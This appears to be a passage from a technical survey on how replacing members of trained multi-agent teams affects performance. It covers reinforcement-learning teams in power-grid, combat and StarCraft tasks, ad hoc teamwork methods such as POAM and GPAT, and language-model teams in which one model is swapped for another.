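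Most of this damage is probably loss from the substitute, but some may be mismatch. If the untrained agent draws too much power at a bad moment, the other four could protect the voltage by using less, but their training gave them no reason to learn this. Retraining the four with the untrained agent held fixed would show how much they could recover, but Fujimoto and colleagues didn't do this. Reporting the rewards of the four original buildings separately would also show how far the damage spread.

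Comparing trained with untrained substitutes therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of loss. Score differences also have more general limits, which a later section covers.

None of the substitutes was a generative agent, so the experiment did not test clones trained on recorded play. A clone trained on recordings of the replaced agent would imitate that agent's habits, and might coordinate better with the remaining agents than an equally skilled agent from outside the team. A clone of another team's play would bring that team's habits instead.

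### When one replacement is enough

All the agents in the power-grid task do the same job, but the five fighters in Hawili and colleagues' combat game have different abilities. Replacing just one fighter usually lowers the team's score. The researchers took their strongest team and replaced one fighter at a time with another of the same class, trained by one of five other methods. This gave 25 mixed teams with a trained substitute. Each played 200 games against each of nine opponents.

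The substitute lowered the team's margin in 24 of the 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. A win takes at least 20 points. Four of the substitutes made the strongest team lose more games than it won. The margin fell most when the substitute replaced the Priest, the only healer, or the Mage, which raises nearby allies' damage by 15%. These results fit the idea behind Mahajan and colleagues' influence weights, that the possible loss depends on how much the team relies on the replaced agent.

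Position explains much of the remaining variation. Within each class, the farther a substitute stood from its teammates, the more points the team tended to lose (average rank correlation −0.84). Fighters can heal and protect each other only at close range, and the four original fighters didn't adjust to the substitute and stood almost exactly where they always had.

Mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, because the substitutes came from teams that ranked below the original one. Some of them may have been weaker agents regardless of their teammates.

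### Replacing strong agents again and again

A team may also face a series of replacements by weaker agents. Thakur and Singhal (2026) studied this in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using four agents that spread out to cover landmarks. Each replacement swaps a strong agent for a weak one. The score is negative and falls further as the agents get farther from the landmarks. A weak agent covers a landmark less effectively than a strong one in the same position.

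A simple greedy policy scored −7.24 without replacements and −28.64 at an event rate of 0.3, the highest tested. If this policy was hand-written, as seems likely, habits learned with old teammates can't explain the fall. The weaker substitutes probably caused most of it, although agents that planned for weaker teammates might have avoided some of it. At higher event rates, the team loses more strong members and loses them earlier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how many are lost.

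#### Whom to blame for a bad result

Replacements also make learning harder. If the score falls after a strong teammate leaves, ordinary training may penalise the remaining agents for whatever they happened to do at the time. Thakur and Singhal address this with turnover-orthogonal credit assignment (TOCA). TOCA estimates the value $Q$ of taking a joint action after a given history when a given replacement event occurs, and splits it into four parts:

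$$Q = \mu + q_A + q_E + q_{AE}.$$

$\mu$ is the average value, $q_A$ is the effect of the action averaged over events, and $q_E$ is the effect of the event averaged over actions. The interaction $q_{AE}$ is how much a particular event raises or lowers the effect of an action. $q_A$, $q_E$ and $q_{AE}$ each average to zero. Training subtracts $\mu$ and $q_E$, so agents get credit only for the parts that depend on their actions.

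Suppose a robot stays at its own landmark half the time and moves to cover a teammate's the other half. There is also a 50% chance that a weak agent replaces the teammate.

| | No replacement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays | 10 | 2 |
| Robot covers | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 4 |

The overall average result is 6.5. When the robot covers and the replacement happens, the result is 6, which is below that average, so ordinary training could discourage covering. TOCA instead compares the 6 with 4, the average result when the replacement happens, and gives the robot a credit of 2.

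In this example, the replacement lowers the average by 5 points, and TOCA attributes all 5 to turnover. In the terms of the five-agent game, only 3 of those points are loss from the substitute. The other 2 are loss from mismatch, because the robot could score 6 after a replacement if it always covered.

Thakur and Singhal argue that training must keep the interaction because the interaction rewards actions that prepare the team for a replacement. Their own assumptions weaken this argument, since they assume that the event is independent of the action given the history, and they define the interaction to average to zero over events. In the example, covering gets an interaction credit of +1.5 with a replacement and −1.5 without one, and the two cases occur equally often. With exact values, these credits cancel out of the expected update, so any benefit from keeping them must come from how training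 approximates that update.

In the experiments, adding the interaction at half weight raised TOCA's score from −41.4 to −38.3 at an event rate of 0.3. The standard method, MAPPO, scored −39.3, and a version of MAPPO whose value estimate took the events into account scored −39.2. At event rates of 0.2 and above, TOCA's average lead over this last version was 0.99 ± 1.01, which is too uncertain to establish an improvement. Thakur and Singhal call it a trend. All four trained methods also scored below the greedy policy's −28.64 at the highest event rate, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the remaining agents could have adapted.

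### One policy in every seat

A team that loses most of its original members can do nearly as well as before. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents with separate policies to collect objects on a grid. They then copied one agent's policy to every member of teams of different sizes. In a team of four, this amounts to replacing three members with copies of the fourth.

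Each agent receives a map of the region where it should work and a combined map of the regions assigned to the others. Copies can act differently because they receive different inputs. The network's input also shows nearby agents without labels to tell them apart, so it can't learn to rely on a particular teammate. An agent earns a point for an object in its assigned region and loses one for a collision.

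| Team size | Separately trained policies: reward / objects | Copies of one policy: reward / objects | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 / 117.8 | 116.1 / 117.6 | +12.6% |
| 4 | 141.5 / 143.8 | 131.5 / 134.1 | −7.1% |
| 5 | 145.6 / 150.0 | 140.3 / 145.8 | −3.6% |

Only the comparison for four agents isolates the effect of copying. The copied policy was always trained for 30,000 episodes, but the separate policies were trained for 10,000 with three agents and 50,000 with five, so the percentages can't be read as the effect of team size. The gain with three agents came without any increase in the number of objects collected, and Takahagi and colleagues attribute it to better coordination, such as avoiding collisions, after longer training.

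The loss was only 7% with four agents, but performance dropped sharply in the power-grid task, although three agents were replaced in both cases. Copies of one policy share the same learned behavior, and in the four-agent case they also had information about where the others were supposed to work. The replacements in the power-grid task had been trained with a different group.

The copies lose specialisation. When several agents were ordered to work in the left half of the grid, the separately trained ones tended to divide that half among themselves, while the copies all collected objects throughout it. Performance also depended on which policy was copied, and copies of the best of the four original policies outperformed the separately trained agents at all three team sizes.

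A game in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* shows why identical policies can be a handicap. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. One player is a stranger who chooses 1 with probability 1/3. If the other two must follow the same policy and choose independently, their best policy is also to choose 1 with probability 1/3, and the team wins 4/9 of the time. If one of them always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins 2/3 of the time. The agents of Takahagi and colleagues can partly avoid this problem when their region maps differ, but agents with the same map differ only in their positions and surroundings.

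Further training more than made up for the loss. Takahagi and colleagues copied the best policy into teams of three and five, then continued training each copy separately. After 3,000 episodes, the team of three scored 22% higher than agents trained from scratch for 10,000. The team of five led a team trained from scratch by 2.5% after a tenth of the training and by 10.9% after 20,000 episodes, but its lead shrank to 3.1% by 50,000, possibly because of overfitting. Because every member kept learning, these gains don't show how much a team could recover if only its original members adapted.

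## StarCraft teams that receive a world-model agent from another run

The substitutes in the power-grid task chose each action directly from their current observation. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues tested world-model agents, which plan ahead by predicting the results of possible actions. They placed one such agent from a separate training run into an already trained StarCraft team. Mixed teams using the researchers' own method typically won more than half of their battles, while those using an earlier method, MARIE, won about a quarter.

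### Small battles with one agent per unit

In the full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) keeps only the control of individual units in a fight, known as micromanagement. Each agent controls one unit and observes only what is within a certain distance of it. At each step, the agent can move, attack an enemy or do nothing. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. In the version that *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* uses, the team earns points for the damage it deals, 10 more for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The map sets the size and make-up of both sides. On one map, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range.

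Many of these fights depend on units shooting the same target. Suppose an enemy dies after ten hits and five Marines fire at the same rate. If all five shoot that enemy, it dies after two volleys. If one of them is a newcomer that hits a different enemy instead, the other four need a third volley, which gives the first enemy more time to shoot back.

### How a world-model agent chooses an action

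MetaMind extends an earlier world model for single agents. Its agents plan each action as follows.

1. A network turns the current observation into a belief $b_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts how each sequence would change the belief and what reward $\hat R$ each step would bring. After $H$ steps, an estimated value $\hat Q$ stands in for the rest of the battle.
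4. The planner shifts its draws towards the sequences with the highest predicted scores and repeats the process.
5. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans afresh at the next step.

The planner is looking for the sequence of actions with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat R(b_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + \gamma^H \hat Q(b_{t+H}, a_{t+H}).$$

Win rates generally rose as $H$ increased from 5 to 15 steps. Going to 20 helped less, because errors in the predictions build up.

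The result of an agent's action also depends on its teammates, so a world model trained with one team learns that team's habits. Suppose an attack gains 10 points if a teammate joins in and loses 5 if it doesn't, while waiting gains nothing. The old teammate joined in 90% of the time, so the model predicts an average gain of 8.5 points and the agent attacks. If the new teammate joins in only 20% of the time, the attack loses 2 points on average. The planner works correctly, but it uses predictions about the old team. The planner that Carroll and colleagues tested in Overcooked failed for a similar reason, because it planned for a much faster partner than it had.

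### Working out what a teammate is trying to do

MetaMind tries to correct such predictions by inferring each teammate's goal and belief from its actions. An agent first learns to do this on its own past play, where it knows the actual goals and beliefs. One network infers the goal from a sequence of actions, and another infers the belief behind an action. To check these inferences, the agent feeds them into its own policy and compares the resulting actions with the ones it took. It then applies both networks to its teammates. This works to the extent that a teammate acts for the same reasons the agent would.

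Wang, Shelim and colleagues prove a condition for inferring the right goal. Let $\delta$ measure how much the teammate's actions differ from what the agent's own model predicts for the same goal, added up over the observed steps. Let $m$ be the margin, which is the difference between the model's predictions for the true goal and for the wrong goal that comes closest to it. The agent is sure to pick the right goal if

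$$\delta < \frac{m}{2}.$$

The guarantee therefore fails first for the newcomers least like the agent. Longer observation may not help. If the newcomer differs from the agent by the same amount at every step, $\delta$ and the lower bound that the researchers can prove for the margin both grow with the square root of the number of steps. If the difference per step is too large, no amount of observation satisfies their condition.

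Agents needed about 5 steps on average to identify a goal when trained on a single map, and about 12 when trained on many. But the goals in these experiments correspond to unit types, so an all-Marine team has only one possible goal. On such maps, recognising goals can't explain why MetaMind performs better with a newcomer. Any advantage must come from inferring beliefs, adaptation or some other part of the method.

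### One newcomer in a trained team

For the replacement test, Wang, Shelim and colleagues trained a population of world-model agents for each of eight maps. They then replaced one randomly chosen member of a fully trained team with an agent from the population and kept the other members fixed. All the agents were world-model agents, so the newcomer differed from the one it replaced in training history but not in type. Strictly speaking, a world-model agent isn't generative, since it plans its actions.

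The test allowed a few interactions for adaptation. MetaMind uses them to fine-tune the network $\Omega$, which infers a teammate's belief from its action. For each action $a_t$ that agent $i$ sees teammate $j$ take, $\Omega$ infers a belief, and the frozen world model $D$ predicts the next one. A slowly updated copy of the network, $\bar\Omega$, then infers a belief from the teammate's actual next action. Training reduces the gap between the two,

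$$\sum_t \big\| D\big(\Omega(a_t, \hat g_t)\big) - \bar\Omega(a_{t+1}, \hat g_{t+1}) \big\|^2,$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the inferred goal. This requires neither rewards nor messages, only the sight of the teammate acting.

The table lists the results alongside the win rates of ordinary teams. MARIE is a world-model method that combines information from all the agents during training. DCWMC is a decentralised world-model method whose agents send each other learned messages.

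| | MetaMind | MARIE | DCWMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams, mean over 13 maps | 83.0% | 80.7% | 56.6% |
| One agent replaced, median, averaged over 8 maps | 62.7% | 25.9% | – |
| One agent replaced, 25th percentile, averaged over 8 maps | 59.4% | 23.0% | – |

MetaMind and MARIE performed almost equally well with their own teammates, but after one teammate was replaced, MetaMind won 2.4 times as often as MARIE. A team's ordinary win rate is evidently a poor guide to how well it will cope with a newcomer.

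The size of each drop is much less certain. The first row contains means, the others contain medians, and the sets of maps differ. The ordinary win rates come from short training runs, most of them 100,000 steps, while the replacement test started from converged teams. Results also vary between experiments. On the map where two Colossi face 64 Zerglings, MetaMind won 29.8% of battles in the main comparison and 43.0% in the test of planning horizons.

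Still, the choice of maps can't explain MARIE's result, at least if the eight maps are among the 13. Even on their eight worst maps, MARIE's ordinary teams won 72% on average, 46 points more than its mixed teams. The same calculation for MetaMind gives 76%, 14 points more than its mixed teams.

MARIE's low score seems to come from its typical mixed team doing badly, rather than from a few disastrous teams among many good ones. For both methods, the 25th percentile is only about three points below the median. Wang, Shelim and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion, that MetaMind has far fewer catastrophic failures.

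Most of MARIE's drop in performance probably comes from a mismatch between the newcomer and its new teammates, since the newcomer was presumably about as good as the agent it replaced. As in the power-grid task, it came from a team trained by the same method.

The reason MetaMind lost less is harder to identify. The researchers credit its inferences about teammates, but they compare whole methods and don't repeat the replacement test with parts of MetaMind removed. They describe the adaptation step only for MetaMind, so some of its lead may come from practice with the newcomer that MARIE couldn't use in the same way. A score from before adaptation would have helped separate the effects of inference and practice. They also don't say whether the remaining agents fine-tune their networks or only the newcomer does.

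Each team had only one agent replaced, so the test doesn't show what a second or third replacement would do. A second newcomer from the same run as the first might even help, as in the matching game, because the two would share habits.

### Messages that lose their meaning

DCWMC failed in a different way. Its agents learn a codebook, a set of symbols whose meanings arise during training. Wang, Shelim and colleagues report that when an agent from another run joined the team, its codebook did not match the others', so the messages became uninterpretable and coordination collapsed.

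Suppose that symbol 7 came to mean "enemy on the left" in the newcomer's training run and "I am retreating" in its teammates' run. The newcomer sees an enemy on its left and sends a 7. Its teammates respond as if it were retreating and leave the position it needed them to hold. They can't detect the mistake from the symbol itself because it has no literal meaning, whereas a Hanabi hint carries some literal information even when it also has a private meaning.

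Communication helps the original team members, but it may therefore make the team more fragile when one of them changes. The old teammates can still understand each other, but they learned to act on messages from everyone. MetaMind avoids this problem by relying on actions, which any agent can observe without a shared code. However, an agent in StarCraft often can't see all its teammates. Wang, Shelim and colleagues acknowledge that MetaMind's inferences get worse when teammates are out of view, and suggest adding short messages for such moments, though newcomers would need to share the code for those messages.

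### Teams with a varying number of unfamiliar members

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) prepares agents for such changes. It gives the example of a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots. Some come from company A and the rest from company B, in proportions that change from job to job. Company A can train its own robots but has no control over company B's.

In the experiments, a team has $M$ members. The learning method controls $N$ of them, where $N$ is drawn at random from 1 to $M-1$ at the start of each episode. The other members, none of which is a generative agent, come from a fixed team that an ordinary training method produced beforehand. Training uses five such teams, each from a different method.

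The learning method, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), gives each controlled agent a running description of its team. An encoder network reads the agent's history $h_i$ and outputs a vector $e_i$. Two decoder networks then try to predict from $e_i$ what all the other agents currently observe and do. Training minimises

$$\big\| f_{\text{obs}}(e_i) - o_{-i} \big\|^2 - \log p\big(a_{-i} \mid f_{\text{act}}(e_i)\big),$$

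where $o_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' true observations and actions. The decoders are needed only in training. Afterwards, the agent computes $e_i$ from its own history and passes it to its policy, which can then respond differently to different teammates. The predictions got better within an episode as the agent saw more of its team, so POAM adapts without changing any weights. It resembles the latent partner models used in Overcooked, but the vector describes the agent's current team and doesn't serve to generate new partners.

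POAM also learns from the fixed teammates' experience. These teammates are competent from the start, so their data helps the value network learn early which situations are good. Leaving this data out made the agents clearly worse on both tasks where this was tested.

#### What the comparisons found

The five tasks were four StarCraft battles and a chase in which at least two of three predators must touch the prey at the same moment. POAM reached a higher final score than the same method without the encoder in the chase and in two of the battles, three Stalkers against five Zealots and five Marines against six. The two methods' final scores were about the same in the other two battles, eight Marines against nine and ten against eleven.

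When the fixed teammates came from new training runs, both methods scored lower than they did with their training teammates. POAM kept a significant lead on the same three tasks and a smaller one on the other two. Training with varied teammates therefore reduced the problem without removing it.

Scores in the appendix of *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* may explain why there was less to gain in the larger battles. VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO are four of the ordinary training methods. POAM-AHT is a version of POAM that always trained as the only controlled agent in its team. The mixed scores are averages over teams that combine a method's agents with agents from the ordinary methods, in every possible proportion. The maximum score is about 20.

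| Training method | 5 Marines against 6: own team / mixed | 10 Marines against 11: own team / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 / 10.6 | 19.9 / 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 / 11.1 | 19.9 / 18.3 |
| IPPO | 16.7 / 10.4 | 19.0 / 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 / 9.8 | 19.9 / 17.1 |
| POAM-AHT | 10.5 / 11.1 | 12.2 / 15.9 |

The four ordinary methods lost 6 to 9 points when mixed in the smaller battle, but only 1 to 3 in the larger one. Ten Marines against eleven is a more even fight than five against six, so the team can probably make more mistakes and still win. If so, the difference comes from the task rather than team size itself.

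#### Results by number of controlled agents

The main scores average over all values of $N$, the number of controlled agents, but the appendix also plots the scores for each value. Each increase in $N$ replaces one more member of the fixed team. POAM and POAM-AHT scored about the same with one controlled agent. With more than one, POAM always scored higher, and POAM-AHT's score fell as $N$ rose.

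A higher $N$ means fewer unfamiliar teammates and more copies of the same policy. POAM-AHT had trained only alongside competent fixed teammates, so each further copy replaces one of them with an agent it never trained with. In the smaller battle, a team of only POAM-AHT agents scored 10.5, while the ordinary teams in the table scored 17 to 19. A policy that works well as a single substitute can therefore be a poor choice for filling several places.

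The same effect is clearer in the three-player game from the previous section, where exactly one player has to choose 1. POAM, controlling two of the three players, scored 48.9 out of a possible 50 over 25 rounds. POAM-AHT scored 22.5, less than the 33.3 that two players could score by independently choosing 1 a third of the time.

Substitutes can also improve a team. Three Stalkers trained with VDN averaged 9.9 points against five Zealots. Teams that mixed these Stalkers with one or two POAM-AHT agents averaged 19.4. The gain from having more capable members was much larger than any loss from mismatch.

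These experiments vary the number of substitutes, but all the substitutes are trained policies. Wang, Shelim and colleagues used world-model agents as substitutes but replaced only one teammate. Neither set of results shows how losses grow with the number of generative substitutes.

### Counting only an agent's own contribution

When a mixed team does well, training has to determine how much of the success each agent earned. POAM gives every controlled agent the full team reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, subtract an estimate of what the others contributed. Agent $i$ receives

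$$R_i = R - \sum_{j \ne i} \big(V_j(s) - \gamma V_j(s')\big),$$

where $R$ is the team reward and $V_j$ is the future reward credited to agent $j$. If the team earns 3 points and the estimates attribute 2 of them to the other agents, agent $i$ gets credit for 1. With this change and two smaller ones, the method beat POAM on the three tasks where POAM had beaten its simpler version. It was again no better in the two larger battles.

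Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams*, use a similar idea to choose between policies after the teammates have changed. Their method is GPAT (Generalized Policy improvement for Ad hoc Teaming). An agent first trains with several teams, one at a time, and keeps the policy it learned with each. In a new team, it compares all these policies at every step and takes the action with the highest estimated value:

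$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q_i(s, a).$$

This rule comes from work on single agents that face a new reward in a familiar environment. In that setting, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as any stored policy. New teammates leave the reward unchanged but alter the environment, so the guarantee no longer holds. The stored values still include rewards that the old teammates earned.

GPAT therefore learns the values $Q_i$ from the agent's own contribution instead of the team reward. The contribution, or difference reward, is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the agent had acted at random. Suppose an agent collects an object worth 1 point, and only one of its four possible moves would have collected it. Its contribution is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If a teammate collects the object and the agent's move made no difference, the agent's contribution is $1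 - 1 = 0$.

In one experiment, two agents collect red, orange and yellow objects. The learner has one policy for collecting red objects and another for orange ones, and its new teammate collects yellow. Once the red objects are gone, the learner should switch to orange. With values based on the team reward, it rated the red policy at 0.72 and the orange one at 0.32, because the red policy's old teammate would have collected everything else. With values based on its own contribution, it rated the red policy at 0.30 and the orange one at 0.56, and it switched.

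The next table gives each method's score as a percentage of what an agent achieved after training directly with the new team.

| Task | GPAT | GPAT with team reward | One policy trained with all earlier teams | Best single stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting, half of the stored skills useful | 95.9 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 79.6 |
| Collecting, all stored skills useful | 94.5 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
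| Collecting, no stored skills useful | 69.7 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Predators and prey | 86.5 | – | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Overcooked | 35.9 | – | 5.4 | 1.6 |

GPAT did best when the new team needed a combination of skills that the agent had learned with different teams. When the agent had learned none of the right skills, it did worst of the four, worse even than the best policy in its own library. In Overcooked it far outscored the alternatives but still missed almost two thirds of the achievable score. Nigam and colleagues suspect that the fixed order of the cooking steps makes coordination harder there.

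The GPAT experiments did not include StarCraft, and the method would need changes to work there because it assumes the agent sees the full state. The teammates in those experiments were trained or hand-written policies that never adapted. GPAT also assumes that only one agent is learning to fit in. If a team lost a member and all the remaining agents used GPAT, each would choose actions as if the others' behavior were fixed, even though all of them were changing. Each would also need a library of policies from several earlier teams, which agents trained by ordinary self-play don't have.

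GPAT doesn't learn from its new teammates after joining them. In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) proposes an extension that would briefly observe the teammates, infer a description of their policy and adjust the stored values accordingly, but reports no experiments with it.

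## Language-model teams in which one model is swapped

Language models can read each other's messages, so a replacement model's messages still make sense to its teammates, unlike in the StarCraft teams with learned symbols. The wording, format and level of detail of those messages can still affect how well the next model works. In one trained team, swapping in a larger, newer model lowered the score at first, mostly because it handled prompts and message formats differently.

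### One text that everyone reads

Xie and colleagues model such a team as agents that take turns extending a single text, which starts with the task. At each turn, one agent, chosen by a fixed rule, reads everything written so far and adds a message.

This process doesn't remove small differences. Two robots can take different routes to the study and still end up in the same room, but when a message makes the same point in different words, every later agent reads a different text.

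Suppose a team solves maths problems in three turns. The first agent drafts a solution, the second checks it, and the third extracts the final answer. A new drafter might put its answer where the third agent doesn't look. It might also check its own work, and the second agent might then change a correct line because it learned to expect a mistake in most drafts.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much a model's reply depends on which model wrote the earlier ones. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. In each pair, the first model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, which the second model wrote. They compared this with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply.

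In one of two tests by Khraishi and colleagues, each of three turns adds requirements such as a keyword or a maximum length, and the last reply succeeds only if it meets them all. Switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The change was significant at the 95% level for 18 of the 72 model pairs, when chance alone would produce about four. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse after GPT-5 nano's replies than after its own, while GPT-5 nano did 13.1 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Khraishi and colleagues think the second model often keeps the format of the earlier replies, whether good or bad.

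The other test asks questions about a passage that stays in view. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5 nano's replies, apparently because it sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of rereading the passage. None of these models had trained together, so habits learned from a particular teammate can't explain the effects. Joint training could add to these effects.

### A larger model joins a trained team

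In *TeamTR*, Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters together as a team. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the team for another 20 stages. They tested the team on AIME24, 30 problems from a mathematics contest for school students, and on ARBench-DC, detective cases in which a model has to question suspects before it answers.

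After a direct swap, accuracy on AIME24 immediately fell by 18 percentage points, the equivalent of five or six problems, and then recovered gradually. In a second condition, the researchers first aligned the newcomer with the model it replaced by collecting 500 texts, each ending where the old model was about to write, and training the newcomer to imitate what the old model wrote next. This nearly eliminated the drop. A third team, which restarted from scratch after the swap, was still behind the aligned team when training ended.

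Xie and colleagues report that the aligned swap ended 27% higher than the direct swap on AIME24 and 24% higher on ARBench-DC. Neither figure measures improvement over the team before the swap. The AIME24 figure is in percentage points, since the aligned team finished at 85.3% accuracy and the direct-swap team at 58.2%. The ARBench-DC figure could be either percentage points or a relative gain, because the researchers plot those results without listing the scores.

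Alignment accounts for less than a third of the 27 points. The aligned team also had several prompt and format fixes that the direct-swap team lacked. The table shows the effect on AIME24 of adding them one at a time.

| Preparation before training resumed | Immediate drop (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct swap) | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same standing instructions for every agent | 12.1 | 67.5% |
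| + newcomer's separate reasoning passages switched off | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| + tool requests converted to a common format | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| + alignment on 500 texts | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The three fixes to prompts and formats removed 12.1 points of the initial 18.3-point drop and added 18.6 points to the final accuracy. Alignment added the last 8.5 points. The fixes might contribute different amounts if applied in another order, and the researchers didn't test alignment without the other fixes.

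#### How better drafts can lead to worse answers

Differences in format explain most of the drop, and habits may explain some of the rest. In the three-turn team, suppose the old drafter is right 40% of the time. The checker repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils a tenth of the right ones, so the team is right in

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 66\%$$

of cases. The new drafter is right 70% of the time, but the checker isn't used to its longer solutions. It now repairs only a fifth of the wrong drafts and spoils three tenths of the right ones, and the team's accuracy falls to 55%. If the checker could at best become as reliable with the new drafts as it was with the old, the team would reach 78%. In the terms of the five-agent game, the better drafter adds 12 points and mismatch takes away 23.

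The real experiment doesn't allow this split, because all three models kept learning after the swap, including the newcomer.

#### What alignment may cost

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the replaced model, $\pi_\theta$ the newcomer, and $\nu$ the distribution of texts from which the 500 examples come. Alignment minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \nu}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

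The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to messages the old model would write. It is zero only if the models behave identically, so perfect alignment would make the 8-billion-parameter model behave just like the 1.5-billion-parameter one while taking more compute to run.

Xie and colleagues stop when the estimated divergence falls below a threshold, set to 0.01 in their standard setup. By a standard inequality, a true divergence of 0.01 limits the average total variation distance between the two models' messages to at most 0.07. The new model therefore starts out writing almost the same messages as the old one would have. Any benefit from its greater ability has to come from later training, which changes its messages in small steps while its teammates adjust. Over 20 stages, this approach worked better than fixing the formats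 alone, but the researchers don't report whether the advantage lasts in longer training.

Switching off the newcomer's reasoning passages made its messages easier for the others to handle, but could also have made it worse at hard problems. Alignment covers only the kinds of text that the old team produced. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The two Qwen generations did so on all 1,000 texts that the researchers checked. The researchers leave models that split text differently to future work.

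In a related experiment with a better outcome, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, replaced two agents in a team of three 4-billion-parameter models with 8-billion-parameter ones, and the team's composite score rose by 10.4%. Their theory requires each new agent to start close to the one it replaces, which alignment is meant to ensure. When this condition holds, the theory guarantees a better lower bound on the team's improvement in training, but not a higher score.

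### Why old recordings cost more in larger teams

Even without a swap, every training update replaces an agent with a slightly different one. *TeamTR* updates the agents one after another within each stage. Reusing rollouts recorded at the start of the stage for all the updates would save computation, but later agents would then train on their teammates' outdated behavior. For example, if the first update teaches the drafter to number its steps, the checker would still learn from drafts written before that change.

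Xie and colleagues prove how the resulting error can grow with the number of agents, $n$. They limit every update to a trust region, so the divergence between an agent's old and new versions is at most $\delta$.

1. A divergence of $\delta$ allows an average total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ between the messages of the two versions. Each update can therefore shift the team's occupancy by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$.
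2. Before the $i$-th agent's update, $i-1$ teammates have already changed. The texts that the team now produces may have drifted $i-1$ times as far from the recorded ones.
3. Judging the $i$-th update by the old rollouts can therefore misstate its value by up to $(i-1)\,c$, where

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, A_{\max}\sqrt{\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and $A_{\max}$ limits how much better or worse a single message can be than the team's average in the same situation.

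4. Over the whole stage, these errors add up to $(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1))\,c = \tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\,c$. Each update also changes the texts that follow it, which costs up to another $c$ even with fresh rollouts.

The total penalties are

$$\text{old rollouts: } \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,c \qquad\qquad \text{fresh rollouts: } n\,c.$$

With old rollouts, the penalty is $6c$ for three agents and $36c$ for eight. With fresh rollouts, it is $3c$ and $8c$. The earlier bound for replaced agents grows only linearly because it makes a single comparison of the team before and after a replacement, while here the errors of $n$ separate updates add up. *TeamTR* therefore records new rollouts before every update, which used about 11% more text in the researchers' main setting.

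Subtracting the penalty $c$ and a term for estimation error from the estimated gain gives a minimum improvement for the stage. This guarantee is weak because the minimum can never be positive if $\gamma$ is 0.5 or higher. Even with exact estimates, the gain computed for an update within the trust region is at most $\sqrt{2}\,A_{\max}\sqrt{\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, and $c$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that limit. Xie and colleagues recommend using the guarantee, as computed in practice, to monitor training and not as a literal lower bound.

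The proof also doesn't cover the swap, because it assumes that each change stays within the trust region, and an unaligned replacement model may be far outside it. The researchers show only that the same guarantee applies to updates made after training resumes, and they state that the swap may lower the score.

#### Teams of two to eight

In experiments with identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 500 maths problems, increasing the team from two agents to eight lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 58.7% with old rollouts but raised it from 83.5% to 87.9% with fresh ones. The difference between judging updates by old and by fresh rollouts grew roughly with the square of team size in the old-rollout experiments (exponent 1.94) and almost linearly in the fresh-rollout experiments (1.07).

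The first exponent fits the theory, but the second is better than the theory predicts. Fresh rollouts keep the drift within a stage from distorting the updates. The proof doesn't imply that they also reduce the drift itself, but the measured drift was much smaller. Perhaps agents that learn from current texts change in ways that disturb their teammates less.

### Taking over another model's history

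A replacement model also reads what others wrote earlier and may pick up their habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this using series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. One model handled the first part of a series, and another took over with the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions.

Strong models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history than after building their own, and weak models did better after inheriting a stronger one's. The effect grew with the difference in ability (correlation 0.93). The quality of the earlier results explains only part of this, because the correlation was still 0.91 in runs where both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks.

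The newcomers also behaved more like their predecessors. When working from its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used short search queries. After taking over from Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed ones, which in one example led it to the right product. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often. Choi and colleagues note that these changes don't prove that imitation caused the differences in score.

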